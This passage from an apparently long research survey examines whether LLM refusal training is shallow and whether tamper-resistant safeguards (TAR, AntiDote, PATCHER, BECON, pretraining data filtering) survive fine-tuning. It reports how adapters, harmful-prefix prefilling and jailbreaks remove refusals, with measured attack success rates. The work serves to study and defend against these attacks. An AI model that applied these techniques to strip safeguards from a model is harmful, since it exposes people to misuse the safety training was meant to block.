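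| Matrix | Threshold count | Stable rank | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from Wikipedia with scrambled words | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Update from preferences | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Update from half-swapped preferences | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
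| Original model's weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

Every update looks almost like noise by threshold count, but is much more concentrated than noise by stable rank. The instruction update looks no different from the Wikipedia and code updates by stable rank. The type of data made more difference in a second model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, where the instruction update fell between the Wikipedia and code updates. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, and Altaf could not explain why.

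In the preference experiment, the model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of new pairs, compared with 51% for the model trained on preferences with half the pairs swapped. Yet their updates had nearly the same shape, and their strongest directions overlapped almost as much as those of two training runs on real preferences. One could therefore tell almost nothing from the shape of the update about whether the model had learned the preferences.

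These experiments used small models, and only one of them received preference training. The instruction and preference data also taught general helpfulness, so an update from training specifically on refusals might look different. Altaf found that updates were concentrated in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the difference between two unrelated OLMo models was also concentrated, even though it doesn't come from fine-tuning.

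Altaf also tested the inference that a small change must be a shallow one. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training barely altered the effective rank of models' weight matrices, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The real post-training update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and a random update of the same size changed it by 0.5%. But the real update turned the base model into a working assistant that solved 64.5% of grade-school math problems, while random updates cut the base model's score from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Premise 3 therefore fails as well, because an update that is small by these measures can still change a model's behavior substantially.

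### Does training change style or knowledge?

The best-known argument that alignment is shallow does not depend on rank. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* tested this with 1,000 prompts and answers that covered varied subjects in a consistent style. "Alignment" here mostly means making a model follow instructions helpfully, which is broader than teaching it to refuse.

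Critics have shown that style and ability improve at different rates. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), about 100 examples fixed most style and formatting errors in math answers, but the answers were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving as the researchers added data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, where a few examples taught the format and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that what a training method is called matters less than the information it supplies, since examples that contain something the base model lacks may produce new behavior.

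Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measure of how much information someone has to add to a model:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, and the researchers count its length in bits. On this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model shortens the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

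Their results support that claim. Without adaptation, the three base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little improvement beyond that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to critics that a task can require little information for a good score and far more for a perfect one.

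But post-training also made the model's math ability much easier to reach. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best math score, while the post-trained version came close to its own best with little more than a kilobyte. Part of this effect may come from training on examples of the same tasks. The program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

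Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured math, translation and instruction-following, and called their models "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with safety. Refusal does fit the basic idea, which is unsurprising because safety training isn't designed to remove knowledge.

### How many words deep is refusal?

The token-depth argument is more directly about safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, with 7 billion parameters each, at every position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

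D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for each possible next token and q is the base model's. For example, if the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model gives the reverse, D is 1.76. If the two models' probabilities are identical, D is zero. In both families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

The opening of a reply strongly affects the rest. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help.

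Training can make a model seem safe by changing only how its replies begin. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening times the probability that the model continues it. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72. Training can lower the product to 0.009 by reducing the first number to 0.01 and leaving the second at 0.9. But if a harmful reply does begin, the model will probably continue it. When researchers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 57% of the time.

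Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most. To test whether this mattered, the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first five tokens. With this limit, training on the same harmful data led to an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that these models stopped refusing largely because fine-tuning changed the opening words of their responses. The method works only if whoever runs the training agrees to use it.

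Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. But deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the safety training, though often less completely. Refusal can therefore extend further into a reply and still be easy to reverse.

Two papers try to explain why ordinary training has this effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals, partly because they influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that training has little effect on later positions because a model already assigns high probability to continuing a reply the way it began.

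With newer training methods, safety training can change more than the first few tokens of a reply. *SAVeR²* reports a model whose token probabilities differ from the original model's throughout its replies to harmful prompts but stay close to them on general questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding whether to help, and most of the change appears around that decision instead of in the first few tokens.

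Reasoning models complicate the argument further. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), they tend to begin with words such as "Okay" even when they eventually refuse, so their opening words are a poor sign of whether they will refuse. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the activations at the first token of the reasoning strongly predict whether the model will refuse, and that the rest of the reasoning has little influence on the decision. The decision may therefore come early even when the opening words don't reflect it.

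A model can also continue a harmful answer while its activations still contain information that could lead it to refuse. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted a harmful answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at the marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and inserting the marker often led the model to refuse.

### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

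Shallow alignment might also be a consequence of how little data it uses. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They compare the two sets of training data to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

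force ∝ |D| × change in fit

|D| is the size of a dataset, and the change in fit is how much worse the model matches it after further training. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. The proof treats the model as compressing all the data together and assumes a particular statistical distribution, while real developers train in stages.

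The researchers tested the idea by saving three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). However, the two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' outputs may have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss.

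In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model that is nearly back to its pretrained behavior. Larger models and models with more pretraining also declined faster at first. But the unsafe examples also taught unsafe behavior, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was a return to pretrained behavior and how much was new learning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same theory to individual training examples.

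Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound works in both directions. When they made models misaligned and then trained them on harmless answers, the misalignment also disappeared after a few training steps. Bad behavior can therefore be easy to reverse too, and easy reversal may be common to behavior that a model has learned recently from a narrow set of examples.

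Their theory predicts a stronger rebound when the training examples are more alike. In its simplest form, the pull on the model is

rebound = −a Σpᵢ² + (1 − a) Σqᵢ²

where a is the probability of an aligned reply, the pᵢ are next-token probabilities in aligned replies, and the qᵢ are those in other replies. A negative value pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose a is 0.9 and unaligned replies spread evenly over ten tokens. If aligned replies always use the same token, the rebound is −0.89. If they also spread evenly over ten, it is −0.08. In the experiments, models trained on a fixed refusal template did lose safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training data was harmless.

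Training also had lasting effects that no longer showed in the models' behavior. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were close to the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned safe behavior faster. The same was true of misalignment, so a model that seems to have recovered may quickly become misaligned again. These results come from supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the researchers tested the theory's predictions without directly measuring the forces it describes.

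### The best remaining case for shallowness

The strongest argument that alignment is shallow is based on what base models can already do. Lee and colleagues found that base models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as chat models do. A base model's replies also become much safer when they start with a suitable opening. Safety training may therefore have needed to do little more than teach the model to use such an opening when it recognizes a harmful prompt.

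Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of alignment such a connection could account for. They trained a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat model by changing only its output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for possible next tokens. This should not have worked if the base model's inner layers had lacked the necessary information.

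The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful replies to 66% of AdvBench requests. With the new output layer, that fell to 0%, the same as the chat model. The new layer provided only part of the benefit in math, where the base model solved 3.7% of problems, the modified model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the output layer accounted for an average of 58% of the chat models' improvement over the base models in math.

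The same method could restore safety after fine-tuning had removed it. Adding the output-layer change to such a model recovered 88% of the alignment effect, which suggests that the inner layers still contained most of what is required for refusal.

This makes a good case that refusing plainly worded harmful requests was one of the more superficial parts of Llama 2's training. But both models scored perfectly, so the test could not show whether they differ on harder cases such as jailbreaks. The modified model also differed more from the chat model later in its replies. A base model trained on the LIMA examples gave harmful replies 84% of the time, so style alone wasn't enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to using the output layer to define superficial knowledge. They found that training only this layer was an inefficient way to adapt a model to math, and they see no reason why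 superficial knowledge must be readable by a single linear layer.

### Refusal is only part of alignment

Even if refusal is shallow in most of these ways, premise 4 doesn't follow. Alignment also includes being honest, understanding what people want and avoiding harm that nobody has asked for. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that finding localized parts of a model that control refusal does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Different parts of alignment could have different depths, as math and refusal did in the output-layer experiment.

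A rank-one adapter can change a model's general conduct as well as whether it refuses requests. But the experiments on both measure a model's answers to test questions. They don't establish whether the model has goals, meaning outcomes it would pursue across many situations, or whether an adapter changes those goals.

One model might refuse because it has a stable aim of preventing harm, and another because it has only learned to begin certain replies with an apology. An adapter might make both answer harmful requests, and the two models could have the same refusal rates as each other before and after the training. The first might still act on its aim in situations that the refusal test doesn't cover, while the second would have no such aim.

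## Can safeguards be built that survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have built safeguards that take more training to remove, but no refusal safeguard has yet survived a wide search for the best attack. Most of these methods train a model against simulated attacks and work best against real attacks that resemble them. Keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data has held up for longer, but it helps only with dangers that depend on specific knowledge.

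Developers would build these safeguards into a model before releasing it. The safeguards have to work even when the person who holds the weights wants to remove them, whereas the repair methods are meant for cooperative users.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights until the model refuses, but doesn't account for later changes to the weights. Tamper-resistant training does this by working at two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker copies the model and fine-tunes the copy to behave harmfully. At the outer level, the developer changes the original weights so that this attack would do less damage, while trying to keep the model's other abilities.

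Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method of this kind, TAR (tampering attack resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ E[S(attack(θ))] + λ₂ K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy's weights after the simulated attack, and E is an average over several kinds of attack. S is low when the attacked copy still behaves safely. K is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its activations stay close to the original ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

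Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each outer step, simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps. The developer measures S on the attacked copies, finds the small weight change that would lower it, and applies that change to the original weights.

TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because an exact calculation would have to trace how a change in the original weights affects every step of the attack. Suppose a model has one weight, equal to 1, and the attack moves it to −1. If the attacked copy would be safer at −0.9, TAR raises the original weight to 1.1, so that the same shift of −2 would end at −0.9. But an attacker who starts from 1.1 might move the weight further, so TAR keeps simulating new attacks.

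The choice of the objective S matters a great deal. To keep attackers from recovering dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximizing the attacker's prediction error, but the error became huge at the start of the simulated attack and soon fell again. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which pushes the copy toward guessing. To protect refusals, they trained the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

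### What TAR protected, and at what cost

For the final version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions on related expert subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. They attacked the model in 24 to 26 ways per subject. The table shows accuracy on these questions and on general-knowledge questions from unrelated subjects.

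| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same biosecurity attacks, models with one of four other safeguards averaged 61–66%, so TAR was a clear advance. But it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

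The protection varied more across attacks than the averages suggest. Six of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so the 68% figure matters more than the 35.2% average.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Across five kinds of fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

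The 2024 version of the paper acknowledges that TAR was not robust to attacks with adapters and similar methods. The 2025 version says TAR's robustness to them varies, and attributes the weakness to the range of attacks used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that training against more kinds of attack would solve the problem.

### Better simulated attackers

In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) train a model directly against adapters. They replace the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network that reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and generates a harmful adapter for the model. This is much faster than training an adapter at every outer step.

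The two networks take turns learning. The attacking network learns to generate adapters that make the model prefer harmful replies, and the model then learns to prefer safe replies with those adapters attached. For each prompt, the model's loss is

−ln σ(s − h)

where s and h are the log probabilities that the attacked model gives to the safe and harmful replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If s is greater than h by 2, the loss is 0.13. If h is greater by 2, the loss is 2.13. The researchers remove the harmful adapter before training the model on ordinary tasks, so that the attack doesn't interfere with learning to be useful.

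The *AntiDote* paper tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was one-fifth harmful. Afterward, the average share of unsafe replies was 38.6% for models with ordinary safety training, 29.0% with TAR and 7.4% with AntiDote. Booster, an earlier method that simulates only a single attack step, averaged 9.6% and did slightly better than AntiDote on one model. But *TamperBench* later found that Booster gave almost no protection against stronger attacks. AntiDote might do better against those attacks, but this experiment can't show that, because Booster also did well in it.

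A generated adapter may also differ from one that a person would train. The main results do not separate adapter attacks from full fine-tuning attacks, so it is unclear how well protection against one works against the other.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks affordable by reusing them. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 300 steps, and the developer records the total weight change, δ. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

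½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ)

where L is the prediction error on safe replies. The model therefore learns to reply safely both with and without the attack. The developer then simulates a new attack and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all. A new 300-step attack before every defensive step would take 300,000 attack steps per round instead of 300. Even so, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the two stages running in parallel.

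The paper also provides a theoretical reason to simulate long attacks. The defender's estimate of how to change the weights has a relative error of at most about

η[M₁T + M₂G(T − T′)]

where η is the learning rate, T is the length of the real attack and T′ is the length of the simulated one. M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the slopes of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits how steep the harmful loss is compared with the safe one. The second term disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, but the first remains. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η², which is small if the developer doesn't reuse it for too long. However, the proof assumes that the simulated attacker has the real attacker's data and learning rate, and a developer who publishes a model knows neither.

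The experiments show how much the data matters. PATCHER's developers fully fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on data that was one-fifth harmful, using harmful examples from three sources. The simulated attacks had used other examples from the first source. The table gives the average attack success rate over three lists of harmful requests.

| Source of harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
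|---|---|---|
| Same as in the simulated attacks | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Second source | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Third source | 57.5% | 48.1% |

PATCHER helped in all three cases, but its advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 9. The measured improvement also depends on the judge. PATCHER's rate in the first row is 59% lower than the ordinary model's with the main judge, but only 22–27% lower when four other language models grade the results.

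### Making harmful training slower

A defender can also try to change the loss surface that an attacker descends during fine-tuning. If the surface for harmful data is nearly flat around the released weights, each training step reduces the loss only slightly. Researchers call this approach model immunization.

Earlier work on immunization tried to make the surface much more curved in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped surface and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the lowest point after t steps is at most

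(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ

times the starting value. After 100 steps, this limit is about 0.003% when κ is 10 and about 90% when κ is 1,000.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, so an attacker might progress much faster than it suggests. An attacker can still reduce the loss quickly if the slope at the released weights is steep. Their method, BECON, therefore reduces the slope as well as increasing the condition number. A short step of length ρ straight downhill lowers the harmful loss by approximately

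ρ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the steepness of the slope. With a step of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.4 if the steepness is 4, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.5. BECON penalizes this drop during safety training, along with the prediction error on safe replies.

Reducing the slope contributed more than changing the curvature. In a test where one-fifth of the data was harmful, 23.9% of replies were harmful after ordinary safety training. Adding the curvature terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding the slope term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%.

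Nguyen and colleagues then gave the attacker full control of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained adapters on harmful data alone. They compared BECON with TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method that makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble random noise. The table gives the share of harmful replies as the attack gets longer.

| Length of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
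| Shortest | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 times as long | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 4 times as long | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 10 times as long | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 20 times as long | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON gave excellent protection against the shorter attacks, but in the longest attack all three methods had nearly the same result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. A flat area around the released weights can delay an attack, but an attacker who keeps training can eventually leave it. They also cite a 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues, which found fundamental limits on defenses that work only by changing the curvature.

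The model remained useful, with some losses. Its MMLU score fell from 45.7% to 45.1%, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. It could still learn harmless tasks, though after training on grade-school math it solved 16.0% of problems, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary model.

BECON can also help keep knowledge from returning after unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. A different 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of biosecurity questions correctly after being trained to unlearn related material. Three passes of retraining on some of that material brought accuracy back to 51%, but accuracy stayed at 26% in a model that had also received BECON. The attack was short, so it doesn't show how long the protection would last.

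### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Another route is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

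An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing material, rather than only remove its refusals. An adapter's small size would not necessarily prevent this. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter stored about 2.2 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 50 million parameters could store 110 million bits, or about 14 megabytes. This is a rough estimate from a small model that memorized random tokens, and applying knowledge of a subject takes more than memorizing text about it.

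Filtering does not prevent several important dangers. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Many harms, such as harassment and fraud, require little knowledge that a filter could reasonably remove. Cyberattacks rely heavily on programming skills, which users want the model to have. Filtering also does not stop someone from training a model to behave harmfully across many areas, as researchers did with ordinary bad advice in the emergent misalignment experiments.

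Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so adding this safeguard to a finished model means retraining it from scratch. Filters miss some harmful material and remove some harmless text, and a larger model might work out the missing facts from related science. The strongest evidence covers only one subject and comes from models far smaller than the most capable ones of 2026.

### How one test setting can mislead

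A defense can look successful because the attack was too weak. The adapter tests in PATCHER are an example. A smaller and a larger adapter were trained on partly harmful data, and the attacks were then repeated with one training setting changed. The comparison included Booster and Vaccine, which trains a model to tolerate disturbances in its activations. The table gives the average attack success rate.

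| Safety training | Smaller adapter, original setting | Smaller adapter, changed setting | Larger adapter, original setting | Larger adapter, changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 67.5% | 8.9% | 73.9% |
| Vaccine | 16.5% | 78.7% | 51.0% | 80.9% |
| Booster | 0.4% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 74.2% |
| PATCHER | 0.7% | 61.0% | 10.3% | 63.3% |

With the smaller adapter and the original setting, the attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time against the ordinary model, so there was almost no successful attack to defend against. PATCHER lowered that rate to 0.7%, a 46% reduction, but neither figure measures how well it defends against an attack that works. With the changed setting, the attack worked, and PATCHER reduced its success by about 10%.

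The same change also weakened PATCHER under full fine-tuning, raising its attack success rate from 20.9% to 64.4%. The ordinary model's rate rose from 51.1% to 79.9%. Pushing the setting further made the attack less successful against both models, so a tester cannot assume that an extreme value is the worst case. Changing another part of the training procedure moved PATCHER's rate between 4.0% and 44.9%.

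Tests of whether a safeguard hinders useful training also need a comparison with an ordinary safety-trained model. PATCHER's model solved 16.6% of grade-school math problems after training with the smaller adapter, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. PATCHER's developers suggest that resistance to weight changes may also make it harder for adapters to teach useful skills. But a model with ordinary safety training solved only 16.0% after the same adapter training, so this result doesn't show PATCHER caused the difference. The suggestion is more plausible for Booster, whose model solved 8.0%.

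### What other researchers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that repeating an attack with different random choices, or slightly changing its settings, could defeat protection that had seemed durable. They advised researchers to claim durability only against clearly defined, thoroughly tested attacks.

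Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim in the final version of their paper. In 2024 they had described TAR as withstanding thousands of fine-tuning steps, with some tests running to 5,000. In the 2025 version they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, and most of their attacks used 500. They did not explain the change, but they cited the durability study and thanked several of its authors for discussions. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, studies of new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last only several hundred.

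*TamperBench* is the broadest of these tests. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defenses. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack. An automated grader scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

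At least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Adapters did about as much damage as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82. A developer therefore gains little by protecting a model against only one of them.

The released TAR model's worst-case harm score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Before any attack, it also answered far fewer MMLU-Pro questions correctly than the undefended model did, about 18% compared with about 45%. Eight percentage points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

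*TamperBench* also applied seven defenses to three models with 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average harm score under deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Booster and three other methods changed the average by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. The remaining two methods cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, but harm scores still averaged at least 0.70 after the attacks.

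Poor tuning of the defenses might have explained these failures, so the researchers searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR. Under a weak attack, with short training and only 2% harmful data, the better settings reduced the harm score of a Qwen3 model with Booster from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full-strength adapter attack, every combination they tried scored at least 0.82. Booster could therefore help a company whose customers accidentally upload a few harmful examples, but it would offer very little protection for published weights.

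There is good evidence that protection against full fine-tuning does not reliably extend to adapters. The original TAR paper reported that its protection did not carry over, and the final version reported mixed results. In adapter tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the TAR model gave harmful replies 42.6% of the time even after the shortest attack. They didn't report an undefended model's score for the same attack, so their test can't show how much TAR helped.

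PATCHER argues that most earlier defenses were designed for adapters and fail against full fine-tuning. A defender therefore has to test against both adapter-based and full fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* tests refusals but not filtered pretraining data, and it does not include AntiDote, PATCHER or BECON. Only two of its models are larger than 8 billion parameters, and it tests those less thoroughly. Both were easy to tamper with. After an adapter attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

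### Misuse without fine-tuning

A broader objection is that someone who holds the weights can misuse a model without training it, so resistance to fine-tuning is not enough.

Defenders can reply that a safeguard is still useful if it makes one common kind of attack harder, and that developers can combine it with other safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning and suggest adding protection against jailbreak prompts. Some protection against fine-tuning may also carry over to other attacks. PATCHER reduced the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak prompt from 53.5% to 15.0%, 12.0% to 1.5%, and 95.5% to 53.5%. Sanyal and colleagues report that AntiDote also did well against most of their 52 attacks, which included jailbreak prompts and changes to the model's internal states.

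This reply supports using several safeguards together, but it doesn't remove the objection. An attacker needs only one method that works, and the last of those jailbreaks still succeeded more than half the time. Filtering pretraining data has an advantage because changing how a model uses its knowledge cannot reveal facts it never learned.

### What a credible test requires

The most important comparison is between the defended model and an undefended one under the same attack. If the undefended model also remains safe, the attack was too weak to test the defense. The tester then has to search for the most effective attack settings for each model separately, since a defense may only have changed which settings work. Attacks should include both adapters and full fine-tuning, and should use harmful data from sources that were not used to train the defense.

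The tester should report the worst result as well as the average, and repeat the attacks to see how much the results depend on chance. People who know how the defense works should also try to break it. The repair method from Lee and colleagues, for example, restored refusals after ordinary harmful training but failed completely against an adapter designed to evade it.

As in any test of refusal removal, the tester has to measure the model's ability before and after the attack. The first measurement also shows how much ability the defense itself removed, as with TAR's low MMLU-Pro score. Without a limit on lost ability, the search in *TamperBench* sometimes chose attacks that had ruined the model. One fully fine-tuned Qwen3 model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, but the grader still rated it harmful. A defense that forces an attacker to do this much damage has partly succeeded, which a harm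 score alone would not show.

The judge that grades replies also needs checking. For PATCHER, a person labeled 650 replies and agreed with 74–81% of the main judge's harmful labels. The judge also missed 14–31% of the replies the person labeled harmful. Errors of this size matter little when attack success rises from 1% to 67%, but they could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two defenses.

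Finally, a test should show how protection changes as the attacker uses more data and training. In the adapter tests by Nguyen and colleagues, BECON did far better than RepNoise against the shortest attack, with 1.0% of replies harmful compared with 13.0%. But if 40% harmful replies counts as unsafe, both defenses failed when the attack was somewhere between four and ten times as long. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would need to know what an attack of that length costs and who could afford it.

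## What does this mean for decisions to release model weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should judge the model by what it can do after someone removes its refusals, because nobody can recall a published model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in 2025, but few comparable tests are public. The developer also has to weigh the large benefits of publishing a capable model, and the added danger may be small if people can already download a similar one.

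### Why the worst case matters

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, because every downloaded copy keeps working whatever OpenAI does. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month.

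After release, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, and a cheaply trained adapter can remove refusals. For someone determined to misuse the model, its knowledge and skills matter much more than its refusal rate at release. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues recommended testing the effects of fine-tuning before release.

Only one person has to remove a model's refusals for others to be able to use the modified version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, who don't change the weights; skilled developers, who can train adapters on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain the whole model; and a few actors with resources like those of an AI company. Anyone in the last three groups can publish a modified model for ordinary users to download.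 This has already happened with image models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

There are two reasons not to look only at the worst case. First, most people use a model as released, so its refusals still protect many of them from harmful answers. Second, the largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But once someone shares a copy without refusals, others don't have to pay for fine-tuning, and running a model usually gets cheaper over time.

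### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

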